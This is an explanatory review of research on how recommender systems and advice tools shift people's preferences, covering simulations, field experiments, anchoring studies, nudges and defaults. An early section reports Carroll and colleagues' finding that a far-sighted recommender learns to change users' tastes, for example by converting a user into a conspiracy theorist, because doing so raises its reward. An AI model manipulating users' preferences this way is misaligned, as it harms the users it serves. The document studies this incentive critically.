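The long-term recommender looks best when judged by the tastes it produced and worst when judged by the other two sets of tastes. The penalty fixed this, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is a large loss for a company that sells advertising.

A real platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so it would have to estimate these scores with a model trained on past behaviour. In the simulation, such a model ranked the recommenders correctly but scored them too leniently, giving the unpenalised long-term recommender a combined score of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would benefit the recommender, and they acknowledge that not all real settings have this property. Their results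 show that a standard training method will exploit such an opportunity, but they don't show how often the opportunity exists.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) later proved a more general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider a person with two possible sets of preferences and a system that can permanently switch the person from the first to the second. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch, because the gain recurs at every step and eventually exceeds any one-time loss from switching. Whether a platform meets these conditions depends on how changeable its users' preferences are and how well its training can find a way to change them.

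Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure counts as −100, because Bob still dislikes it, and each later one counts as +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, converting him is 100 worse over one step, equal over two and 100 better over three.

Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets a click today but loses trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight possible goals for a system whose users can change. Serving users' initial preferences can keep them from outgrowing their views, while serving their final preferences leaves the system free to change those preferences. The most cautious goal allows an action only if the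 person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have, and in Bob's case this permits only doing nothing.

That rule leaves the assistant more room to help the laptop buyer, who would choose A without help. Steering the buyer to B breaks the rule, because B is worse than A under the old weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Recommending C is allowed, because C beats A by 7.4 to 6.8 under the old weights and by 7.5 to 6.5 under equal ones. The rule therefore lets an assistant find people better options, but not steer them to options that look better only under the preferences it has given them.

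### The sleep reminders that kept people up

Field evidence on these loops is scarce because platforms rarely run randomised experiments on their recommenders and let outsiders analyse the data. One of China's largest short-video platforms ran such an experiment from 29 April to 6 May 2022. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, posted June 2026) reports the results.

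The platform had 28 celebrities record clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small constant to the ranking scores of these clips for a randomly chosen 10% of users. It stopped adding the constant once a user had received one reminder. The campaign replaced at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user is served in a day.

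Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign week, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. The increase in total use fell to about 1% and had faded by the seventh week after the campaign, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

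Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign. That percentage is relative to an average that includes the third of users who never opened the app at night that week, so the increase over these viewers' own habits must have been smaller, though still remarkable for one short clip.

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what the recommender learned. Before the campaign, it may have underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and shown them few, so it collected little evidence that it was wrong. The reminders provided that evidence, and the recommender revised its predictions. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment, games and anime each made up a larger share of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's, while books and cars made up smaller shares. The changes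 were small. Celebrity videos rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.04%, averaged over a group in which most people never received a reminder.

Did people's tastes change, or only their feeds? To find out, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

The share played rose in almost every category, with no significant relation to how close the category was to celebrity content. If the clips had made people fonder of celebrities, the share should have risen most for celebrity videos and similar categories. Recommendations did increase more for categories closer to celebrity content. Together, these results suggest that the feed changed without anyone acquiring a special taste for celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute the broad rise in the share played to better matching within categories.

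These tests don't rule out another explanation. The campaign may have got some people into the habit of watching at 3 a.m., and the platform's scores depend partly on the time of day. People who watch later would then see more of whatever the platform recommends at night, even if it had learned nothing new about them. This could explain why games gained 3.9% and celebrity videos only 0.6%. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would have repeated old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed, but a habit of staying up later could do both.

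Another result supports their account only weakly. They expected the feed to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates matched this pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The experiment gives good evidence that a small, temporary change can alter behaviour for two months, and some evidence that the recommender adapted. It doesn't settle whether tastes changed. To test this, the platform could show both groups the same videos at the same hour some months later and compare what they watch. Luo and colleagues also had no measure of sleep or satisfaction. "Better matching" means that people watched more videos, many of them in the middle of the night, when they may, on reflection, have preferred to sleep.

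### Do feeds change attitudes?

Attitudes are easier to test than tastes, since researchers can ask people with different feeds the same questions. In experiments run with Meta during the 2020 US election, replacing the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Two large studies from 2026 complicate that result.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. This let them study the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

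Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved an index of policy attitudes and views on current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

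The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists. People who switched to it were more likely to follow at least one conservative account (11.7% versus 8.0%). Posts from these accounts still appear in a chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier effects. This may be why the Meta experiments found no effect.

No participant turned the algorithm on and then off again, though. Gauthier and colleagues inferred persistence by comparing two groups, one of which had chosen the chronological feed and might react differently to any change. Following a new account also doesn't necessarily mean that someone's taste has changed. Some people may have come to want more conservative commentary, and others may have found an account they would have followed years earlier if they had known about it, like the laptop buyer who discovers C.

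The other study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), changed the ranking instead of switching it off. It used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five alternative rankings promoted or added material such as posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from credible sources. Taken together, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. This small effect equals about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. A shorter experiment on X had found a similar reduction, of 2.1 degrees, which makes a chance result less likely.

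People in the treated groups spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, but reported somewhat worse experiences overall. A platform that looked only at time spent would have counted the change as an improvement on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so Stray and colleagues expect larger effects on polarisation if a platform made the same changes everywhere.

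Both studies found that a feed can change people's political views, but by amounts too small for most of them to notice. Neither measured whether people came to want different things from the feed itself.

### Users who hold back

Some people try to influence what an algorithm predicts about them by changing how they behave. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) studied 657 people using a music player they had built. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second. The songs were random in both groups, so the difference came from what people believed about the algorithm. People who expected personal recommendations at the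 end also behaved differently from those who didn't.

Participants were told what the algorithm tracks just before using it, which is a strong prompt, so people probably do less to steer their recommendations in everyday life. But nearly half of the participants reported doing so on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked because they feared getting too much of the same, and some browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. The software can't easily distinguish this behaviour from boredom, so if someone skips a favourite song to avoid a week of similar ones, the site records a dislike.

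Those users wanted better recommendations, whereas *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who want to keep their own opinions. An opinion is a number between −1 and 1. Each time a person clicks, their new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the opinions of people around them and the recommendation. If they don't click, the average leaves out the recommendation.

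In the version without a social network, the person's current opinion replaces those of others. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the original opinion, 0.3 for the current one and 0.2 for the recommendation, and that someone starts at 0 while the site always recommends content at 1. Their opinion is 0.20 after one click and 0.26 after two, and it levels off at about 0.29 if they keep clicking. If they skip the third recommendation instead, it falls back to 0.10.

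In the model, cautious users click less often each time their opinion strays too far from where it began. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this limits the drift. But if the recommendations and other people's opinions are far enough from the user's own, the probability of clicking falls to zero, so the user protects their opinion by giving up the recommendations. This is worthwhile only for users who care enough about keeping their opinion, relative to enjoying the content. Friends who keep clicking can still pass on the site's influence to them.

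Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that opinions revert when people stop clicking, and that people notice when their opinions have shifted. The lasting changes in whom X users follow cast some doubt on the first assumption. The second is also a strong assumption, since the first round in the toy model moves the user's taste by less than 0.01, which would be hard to notice.

Users who hold back can also overcorrect. Suppose the user with a taste of 0.6 for topic A worries about seeing too much of it and skips half of the A videos they would have clicked on. They then click on 30% of the A videos and 40% of the B videos. Even a site that corrects for how often it showed each topic will estimate their taste for A at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Under the squared rule, it then shows A only 36% of the time. The user's real taste for A falls from 0.60 to 0.576 in one round, a bigger change than the one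 they were trying to prevent.

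## How a displayed recommendation changes what people value

Many sites use predictions to decide what appears on the page and also display them, as a star rating, a percentage match or a "recommended for you" badge. Suppose the laptop shop puts "9 out of 10 for you" beside laptop B and nothing beside A. The user, who slightly prefers A, might now buy B for any of three reasons.

The score may inform users, who may conclude that the software has information the page leaves out, such as a test in which B's battery earned a 10. It may also act as an anchor, meaning that users shift their own judgement toward a number they have just seen, even if the number is uninformative. Or it may make going against the recommendation riskier, because people who ignore advice and then regret a purchase also blame themselves for not listening.

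| Effect of the displayed score | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 6.6 | A |
| Informs: the user now gives B's battery a 10 | 6.8 | 7.0 | B |
| Anchors: the user's total for B moves a tenth of the way to 9 | 6.8 | 6.84 | B |
| Makes departing costly: choosing A carries an expected regret of 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.6 | B |

The user buys the same laptop in each case, but the purchase isn't equally valuable to them. If B's battery really deserves a 10, the information has brought the user closer to their considered preference. An anchor shifts the user's judgment just as far when the number is arbitrary. If the score only makes it harder to go against the recommendation, the user's opinion of both laptops stays the same, and the difficulty would disappear if the shop removed the score.

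The MovieLens experiment by Aridor and colleagues is good evidence that recommendations give people information. The effects of anchoring and of the drawbacks of going against a recommendation are harder to isolate, because someone who moves toward a recommendation may simply have believed it.

### Ratings that pull on ratings

Gediminas Adomavicius of the University of Minnesota and three co-authors tested whether anchoring affects people's tastes by asking them to rate television episodes they had just watched. Their paper *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports that viewers' ratings moved toward whatever rating the recommender displayed.

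In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The experimenters showed everyone except a control group a rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5, which they presented as a personal prediction although it had nothing to do with the viewer's tastes. Some people saw it before the episode and others afterwards, but always before giving their own rating. The experimenters told some of those who saw it beforehand that the system was still in early development.

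| When viewers saw the prediction | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in development" | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

The control group gave the episode an average rating of 3.22 stars. When the predicted rating shown before the episode was three stars higher, viewers' own ratings were 0.70 stars higher, or about 0.23 stars for each extra star displayed. The difference was nearly as large when viewers saw the prediction after the episode, so the prediction can't have affected ratings only by changing how people experienced the show.

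The gap shrank to 0.25 stars when people had reason to doubt the system, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Adomavicius and his co-authors conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, so people aren't only anchoring on the number they see. This experiment alone supports that conclusion only weakly, because each group had about 30 people and the difference between the two gaps, 0.45 stars, has a standard error of about 0.35.

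Another experiment shifted a working recommender's real predictions up or down. Overall, the effect on people grew in proportion to the size of the shift over the range tested.

Viewers may have liked the episode more, or they may only have been unsure how many stars to give it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*. Part of the bias arises because the prediction and the viewer's rating use the same scale. Graphical displays of the prediction produced less bias than numbers did, but none eliminated it.

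### From stars to money

If recommendations only affected how people pick a number of stars, the effect should disappear when people answer in money. The same team tested this with digital songs in three experiments with a total of 169 students, reported in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018). Participants said how much they would pay for songs they didn't own. In the first experiment, the system displayed random ratings that participants believed were based on their tastes. In the second, the system made real predictions and the researchers altered them. In the third, participants had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price.

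Willingness to pay rose with the displayed rating in all three experiments. The team's article for managers, *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* (MIT Sloan Management Review, reposted by Low, 2018), reports an increase of 12% to 17% per star in the first. The statistical appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* implies increases of roughly 18%, 13% and 10% per star, respectively, so the 12% to 17% range fits the first two experiments together better than the first alone. An earlier announcement, the Carlson School of Management's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), gave 10% to 15%.

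These are large effects for a meaningless number. A listener who would pay 60 cents for a song displayed with two stars would pay about 81 cents if it were displayed with five, at 10% per star, or 98 cents at 18%.

Participants' real tastes still mattered more than the random ratings. The researchers also calculated a genuine prediction for each song from the participant's ratings of at least 50 others. In the first experiment, where participants didn't see this prediction, each extra predicted star was associated with about a 49% increase in willingness to pay. On a logarithmic scale, a random star had about 40% as much influence as a star that reflected the listener's own taste. That comparison somewhat overstates the random star's relative influence, because the genuine predictions were typically off by 0.78 stars, which makes the effect of taste on willingness to pay look weaker than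 it is.

Listening to a sample didn't eliminate the effect, and in the third experiment the effect showed no sign of fading as people worked through the songs. Participants may still have been rational. Someone who has heard a song once may not know how they will feel about it after twenty plays, and could reasonably give some weight to a prediction based on their own ratings. For participants who reasoned this way, the random stars were false information as well as an anchor. The television result is harder to explain this way, because a recommender's prediction gives people little information about how much they enjoyed the last twenty minutes.

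Both studies are early, and they tested star ratings without explanations for sitcoms and songs. Current assistants name a product and give reasons. Their effect may be smaller if users find reasons easier to check than a number, or larger if users find reasons more persuasive.

### When the prediction affects its own test

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that anchored ratings misrepresent users' preferences and, because the recommender uses them as inputs, make its later recommendations worse.

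The film site in the earlier example predicted a rating of 2.5, received a 4 and used the error of 1.5 to correct its later predictions. If the user had seen the prediction first and moved toward it as much as the television viewers did, the rating would have been about 3.65. The error would have been only 1.15, so the site would have looked more accurate than it was and made a correction about a quarter smaller.

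The de-biasing paper explores adjusting ratings after users submit them as one remedy. If each displayed star shifts ratings by 0.23, the site can work backwards from 3.65 to 4. But 0.23 is an average, so the correction would overshoot for a user who had ignored the prediction.

A site could also ask for the user's opinion before showing its own. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites studies by Green and Chen and by Fogliato and colleagues in which people followed an algorithm's advice more closely when they saw it at the start than when they first made a provisional judgement. The television experiment didn't test this, because even the viewers who saw the prediction after the episode saw it before they rated the episode.

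### When overruling the assistant has a price

McLaughlin and Spiess model people who understand a recommendation perfectly and still follow it too often. In their model, a designer and a decision-maker, such as a doctor, want the same outcomes. The algorithm recommends an action, and the doctor combines the recommendation with what she knows to make a decision. Her losses differ from the designer's only in that a mistake is worse for her if she made it against the algorithm's advice.

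Suppose that, after taking the algorithm's advice into account, she thinks a patient is ill with probability 0.4. Missing the illness costs 10 and treating a healthy patient costs 8. The expected costs are

no treatment: 0.4 × 10 = 4.0

treatment: 0.6 × 8 = 4.8

so she shouldn't treat. Now suppose the algorithm has recommended treatment, and a missed illness after overruling it would cost her 13, perhaps because the hospital would investigate. Not treating now has an expected cost of 0.4 × 13 = 5.2, and she treats. She still thinks the probability is 0.4, and the patient's interests haven't changed, but the patient gets a treatment that is worse by 0.8 on average.

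In general, she should treat when the probability of illness exceeds

cost of needless treatment / (cost of needless treatment + cost of a missed illness)

which is 8/18, or 0.44. The extra penalty of 3 makes the denominator 21 and lowers the threshold to 0.38. Patients whose probability lies between 0.38 and 0.44 receive treatment only because the algorithm recommended it. The penalty has no effect when the doctor is certain, because then she doesn't expect to make a mistake.

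The penalty can come from an institution. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation may face criticism if the defendant commits a crime, whereas nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done. The penalty can also be psychological. Under prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people evaluate risks, losses relative to a reference point count for more than equal gains. If the recommended action sets the reference point, overruling it and being wrong feels like a loss. A doctor who weighs such losses 1.3 times as heavily as gains behaves as if the penalty were 3. If she weighs them twice as heavily as gains, her threshold falls to 0.29.

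Shoppers don't have to justify their choices to an employer, as hospital doctors might, but they may still dread being wrong after ignoring advice. In this model, the recommendation leads shoppers to value agreeing with the assistant, while they care about price and battery life as much as before.

### Advice that sometimes stays silent

In the model, the remedy is to give the distorting recommendation less often. One example shows how much this can help. The doctor and the algorithm each see a separate clue, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. The patient is ill if the two clues add up to at least 1, and missing an illness is as bad as treating a healthy patient. The table compares a doctor who overrules the algorithm freely with one who is so afraid of missing an illness that she never overrules "treat".

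| The algorithm's advice | Errors if she overrules freely | Errors if she never overrules "treat" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| "Treat" if its clue is above 0.5, otherwise "don't treat" | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| "Treat" or "don't treat", with the best cut-off for that doctor | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| "Treat", "don't treat" or "don't know", with the best cut-offs | 8.3% | 10% |

With only two possible recommendations, the fearful doctor does best when the algorithm recommends "treat" only if its clue is above two-thirds. When "don't know" is added, the algorithm recommends "treat" only above 0.8 and shows "don't know" between 0.4 and 0.8, where she can use her own clue without fear. Adding this option lowers her error rate by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the doctor who overrules freely. Both doctors gain because three possible messages carry more information than two, but the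 fearful doctor also gains from seeing "treat" less often.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none when the penalties are large and the algorithm has much less information than the person using it. Without penalties, a recommendation that people interpret correctly can't make their decisions worse on average.

Some algorithms report a probability instead of an action, and people may read a high probability as an instruction. When they do, hiding mid-range scores can improve decisions even though it gives people less information. Similarly, a laptop assistant could show A and B without a recommendation badge when it can't predict which one suits the user.

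These results assume that showing no recommendation carries no penalty and that people know what its absence means. They also assume that the decision-maker was right to begin with about how much each kind of mistake matters. If a doctor cares too little about missed illnesses, pressure to follow a recommendation to treat might help her patients.

The model doesn't measure the penalties, but McLaughlin and Spiess point to evidence that fits it. Albright (2023) found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions. Banker and Khetani (2019) found that algorithmic advice led people to choose options that were clearly worse than others available. In the laptop example, this would be like choosing the decoy, E, over B, which no change in the weights on price and battery life could justify. Those people must have believed that the algorithm had other information, or felt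 drawn to follow its advice for reasons unrelated to the product.

### Learning about a plan, or learning what to value

Honest advice can also change what people care about, because giving it means putting a value on each feature. In *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) tried to separate this effect from ordinary learning in a randomised trial on prescription drug insurance. Older Americans can buy this insurance through Medicare, the public health programme, and choose among private plans each autumn. California, where the trial took place in late 2016, had 22 plans. A plan's cost depends on the drugs a person takes, and an official rating of up to five stars summarises its quality.

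The trial enrolled 1,185 patients of a Californian medical group and randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group received reminders and links to public resources. The second group used an online tool that imported their drug lists from their medical records and showed each plan's star rating and estimated total cost for them. The third group used a version of the tool that also gave each plan a personalised "expert" score out of 100 and labelled the three highest-scoring plans as recommended.

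The software calculated the score from just the estimated cost and the star rating, both of which the information-only group also saw. The score therefore added a judgement about how much a star is worth in dollars, but no new facts about the plans. Both versions listed the plans in the same order, so position in the list couldn't explain a difference between them.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of information only | Effect of information and score |
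|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plans | 28% | +1 point | +8 points |
| Average saving in expected cost | $112 | +$59 | +$94 |
| Chose one of the three top-scoring plans | 39% | +5 points | +6 points |
| Spent more than an hour choosing | 75% | +6 points | +8 points |

These figures include people who never opened the tool. The increases in switching and savings were statistically significant with the score but not with information alone, though the evidence that the score increased switching more than information alone did is borderline (*p* = 0.10). The increase in people choosing a top-scoring plan could be due to chance in both groups. People who received the advice spent longer on the decision, so it didn't work by saving them effort.

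To test whether people valued the plans differently, Bundorf and colleagues fitted a model of choice to the plans people picked before and after the trial. In the model, a plan's appeal depends on what people believe about its features and how much weight they give each one. If information alone changes people's choices, they must have been unsure about the features. If adding the score changes their choices again, Bundorf and colleagues infer that people were also unsure about the weights.

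People's choices implied that an extra star was worth $740 in the information-only group and $483 in the group that also saw the score. Suppose plan X costs $600 more than plan Y and has one more star. X is the better buy if a star is worth $740, but Y is better if a star is worth $483. The dollar figures are imprecise, with standard errors of about $100 each, but the difference between the two groups' underlying weights on quality is clearer (*p* = 0.01).

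The control group's choices imply a value of roughly $500 a star, close to the figure for people who saw the score. Bundorf and colleagues attribute the higher figure among people who saw only the information, $740, to better knowledge of the plans. Someone who isn't sure how many stars a plan has can't respond much to them, and so seems to care less about quality than they do. If that is right, $740 is what a star was worth to informed people before anyone advised them, and the score moved them away from that value.

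But the score could have changed choices without changing anyone's weights. Participants may have assumed that an "expert" score drew on facts they couldn't see, anchored on a number such as 95 out of 100, or felt uneasy rejecting a plan labelled as recommended. Any of these would register in the choice model as a change in weights, because people who follow a formula choose as if they shared its priorities. The trial separates the effect of facts about the plans from the recommendation's other effects taken together. Researchers could test whether participants had adopted the new weights as their own by asking them to choose again a year later with the costs and stars but no score.

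The savings also don't show whether the advice helped. Bundorf and colleagues estimate that people choosing by the control group's preferences would spend $239 more on average than they would in the plan with the highest expert score. Some of that may be waste, and some may be what people would willingly pay for a familiar insurer or for protection against future illness, neither of which the score takes into account. Judged by the preferences of the group that saw the score, choosing by the control group's preferences leaves people only $82 a year worse off on average. Even that figure assumes that people's preferences after the advice are the right ones, which is what's in question.

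### Who asks for advice

Only 4% of the 29,451 people invited joined the trial, and those who then logged in to the tool were already keen shoppers. In the group with scores, people who used the tool switched plans 27 percentage points more often than those who didn't. Using the tool accounted for 10 of those points, and the other 17 came from differences between the people who logged in and those who didn't.

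Bundorf and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate how the effect varied with characteristics such as age, income, health and use of online medical records, and to predict the effect for everyone they had invited. They predicted that the tool with the score would raise switching by 8 points among people who joined and by about 11 among those who didn't. Only 39% of the fifth of invitees with the largest predicted response had ever used their online medical records, compared with 99% of the fifth with the smallest.

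Bundorf and colleagues offer two explanations for why the people likely to respond most were the least likely to sign up. An online tool takes more effort for people who rarely use one. People may also underestimate what they could gain, since someone who doesn't know that another plan would cover their drugs better has little reason to look for advice. If so, simply offering a tool would help well-informed people most.

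The pattern is only suggestive. The trial was too small to rule out that the tool affected everyone equally, and the predictions extend its results to people who differ from the participants. People who declined to join the study were also not necessarily declining advice, and some might have used the same tool on Medicare's own website.

A larger response doesn't necessarily mean a larger benefit either. With information alone, predicted savings were about $13, or nearly 50%, higher for people who hadn't joined than for those who had. With the score, the difference was only about $2.50 and could be due to chance, even though non-participants were predicted to switch more. They may have been easier to persuade without having more to gain from switching.

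## Nudging users toward choices judged better

Designers can also steer users on purpose, because they believe users would otherwise choose badly. Suppose the laptop shop's staff think buyers pay too little attention to battery life. They could make B the default, so that a buyer who clicks straight through gets it. They could remind a buyer who looked at B yesterday that it is still in stock, and send the reminder when the buyer's old laptop is low on battery. They could also describe A's battery as "flat by lunchtime" instead of "lasts all morning". These are all nudges, because both laptops stay on sale at the same prices.

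*Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, by Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues, gives several reasons people keep defaults: deciding takes effort, the preselected option seems to be the firm's recommendation, and giving it up feels like a loss. The researchers worked with a maker of premium cars whose customers assemble their cars online, part by part. Their estimates imply that preselecting a part multiplied the odds of a customer choosing it by about 2.8, enough to raise a 20% share to about 41%.

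*The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2012) studies home energy reports, which are letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. Households cut their use within days of each of the first few letters, but the response then decayed rapidly. According to the summary in *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment* (Knittel and Stolper, 2025), these ups and downs between letters later died away, and savings were still growing after two years. Once the letters stopped, the savings shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. The timing of reminders therefore seems to matter most at the start, before new habits have formed.

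### What carries over from an accepted default

People can learn about their own tastes from what they choose. Someone who picks a good hotel may conclude that they care about quality, and then pick a better rental car too. Donkers and colleagues expected this to happen less when people merely accept a default, because accepting takes less thought.

In one study, 1,589 Americans imagined a trip to Toronto. A four-star hotel cost $139 a night, only $5 more than a three-star one, so over 90% took it whether or not it was preselected. They then chose between a standard car at $42 a day and a luxury one at $49.

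| Before choosing a car | Chose the luxury car |
|---|---|
| Chose a hotel, with nothing preselected | 45.1% |
| Chose a hotel, with the four-star one preselected | 33.3% |
| Had not yet chosen a hotel | 31.6% |

Almost everyone who chose a hotel chose the same one, so the gap between 45.1% and 33.3% comes mainly from how they chose it.

On the car maker's website, a set of luxury defaults raised spending on the preselected parts by €1,202 but lowered spending on the other parts by €640. A more modest set raised both, by €627 and €394, which brought in more overall. The comparison between the two sets is more reliable than the comparison of either with the baseline, because customers were assigned to the sets at random, whereas the baseline customers hadn't volunteered for the trial version of the site. Donkers and colleagues suggest that an expensive default uses up part of the buyer's budget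 without giving them a taste for expensive parts.

If this holds for assistants, a bad default does less lasting harm than a bad choice the user has been talked into. A buyer who accepts B without thinking gets the wrong laptop but may still put a weight of 0.6 on price. Users would also learn less from accepting a good default than from being persuaded to make a good choice. Software that learns from purchases should treat an accepted default as weak evidence of what the user wants. But the choices in these studies were parts of a single trip or car, so the studies don't show what carries over to a purchase months later.

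### Who gets the nudge, and in which direction

Machine learning can select who receives a nudge, using data from an experiment that assigned the nudge at random. Knittel and Stolper used 15 such experiments with energy reports, covering 902,581 customers of Eversource, a New England utility. Their method, called a causal forest, repeatedly splits households into groups by features such as past consumption and home value. Within each group, it compares households that got reports with households that didn't. It then combines the results from many different sets of splits to predict each household's saving.

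The average saving was 9 kilowatt-hours a month, about 1% of consumption, but predicted savings ranged from roughly 1 to 33. Sending reports only where the predicted social benefit exceeded the cost would have made the programme's net benefit three to five times as large. A much simpler model that used only past consumption did nearly as well.

This kind of targeting predicts how much a nudge will change someone's choice, but not whether it should. If a savings default raises two workers' saving equally, but only one of them would want that on reflection, software trained on the results will predict the same effect for both and enrol both. To treat them differently, the software would need evidence of what each would choose after careful thought.

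Electricity is an easier case because society benefits from reduced pollution whichever household uses less. But using less may not be in every household's own interest.

### The same letter, welcome and unwelcome

Home energy reports still go to millions of households every year, according to ACEEE's *Home Energy Reports Deliver Real Savings* (2026). In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2016), Allcott and Kessler studied how much recipients value the reports, using a programme for about 10,000 gas customers in upstate New York. After one winter of reports, they asked recipients to choose between another winter of reports and cheques for various amounts. In an example from the research centre J-PAL, a household that prefers four more reports and $9 to a cheque for $10 values the reports at $1 or more. The choices also allowed for negative values, since some people would pay not to receive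 the reports.

Households valued a second winter of reports at just under $3 on average. But 34% put the value at zero or less, and about 60% put it below what the reports cost society. More than 30% would have paid over twice that cost.

The average value was only about 54% of what households saved on their bills. Those figures imply a saving of roughly $5.50, with about $2.50 of it offset by the money, time, discomfort or guilt involved in achieving it. Suppose a utility records a saving of $5.50 for each of two households. One switches off lights in empty rooms, which takes effort it values at 50 cents, so it gains $5. The other turns down the heating, sits in the cold and feels judged by its neighbours, which together are as bad for it as losing $8, so it ends up $2.50 worse off.

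Standard evaluations leave out these costs. In the later version of their study, Allcott and Kessler (2019) found that the reports still increased social welfare, but that standard evaluations overstated the gain by a factor of 3.7. They put the possible overstatement across all home energy reports at $620 million and estimated that better targeting would double the welfare gains. This targeting comes closer to what is right for each household because it accounts for how much households value the reports as well as how much energy they save.

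Willingness to pay is an imperfect measure of a nudge's benefit, since a household might pay to avoid a report that would have helped it. Allcott and Kessler reduce this problem by surveying people who had already received the reports for a winter.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges under the name "libertarian paternalism". Their standard, as Sunstein states it in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, is that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". They argue that people have limited attention, put things off and make predictable mistakes. A nudge can help as a satellite navigation device does, by proposing a route the driver is free to ignore. People may have good reasons to reject a nudge, and unlike a ban, a nudge lets them act on those reasons.

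Sunstein adds that people sometimes prefer not to choose. Someone who finds pensions boring may be glad of automatic enrolment, and respecting that wish isn't paternalistic. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026), he accepts that nudges aren't always best. They work better than mandates when people differ, but the case for a mandate is stronger if nearly everyone errs. It makes sense to leave people alone if they are well informed and unbiased.

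The standard doesn't specify when people should judge their choices. A laptop buyer who has come to give battery life more weight will approve of B afterwards but would have rejected it before. A nudge that changes what buyers care about can therefore produce the approval used to justify it. Reminding buyers of a fact they already care about avoids this problem, as does a default that leaves their weights unchanged.

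### What people do with power over others' options

Under the standard, designers should also aim at what users want, even if the designers want something else for them. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) tested whether people do this. They gave 303 participants in Cologne, called choice architects, control over the options of later participants. One menu offered a choice of €15 in six months, €2 today plus €9 in six months, or €4 today plus €2 in six months. The architects could remove options or advise against them, and their own pay didn't depend on what they did.

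Across the main menus, architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient one only 5.1% of the time. About 38% of architects never removed an option. Those who restricted a menu thought in 65% of cases that the restriction made the other person better off.

Choice architects removed impatient options at least as often when Ambuehl and colleagues delayed all the payments by a week, which takes away most of the temptation of immediate money. So they weren't protecting people from that temptation. Those who were more patient in their own choices imposed more patience on others. Architects also wrongly assumed that other people would choose much as they did, so patient architects set stricter limits without expecting those limits to stop more people.

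The architects paid some attention to the person affected. If they learned that someone was impatient and often regretted it, they let that person take about €0.31 less today than someone who was impatient and happy about it. But they usually knew nothing about the person and relied on their own ideals instead. That would have left somebody who needed €4 today to pay a bill worse off.

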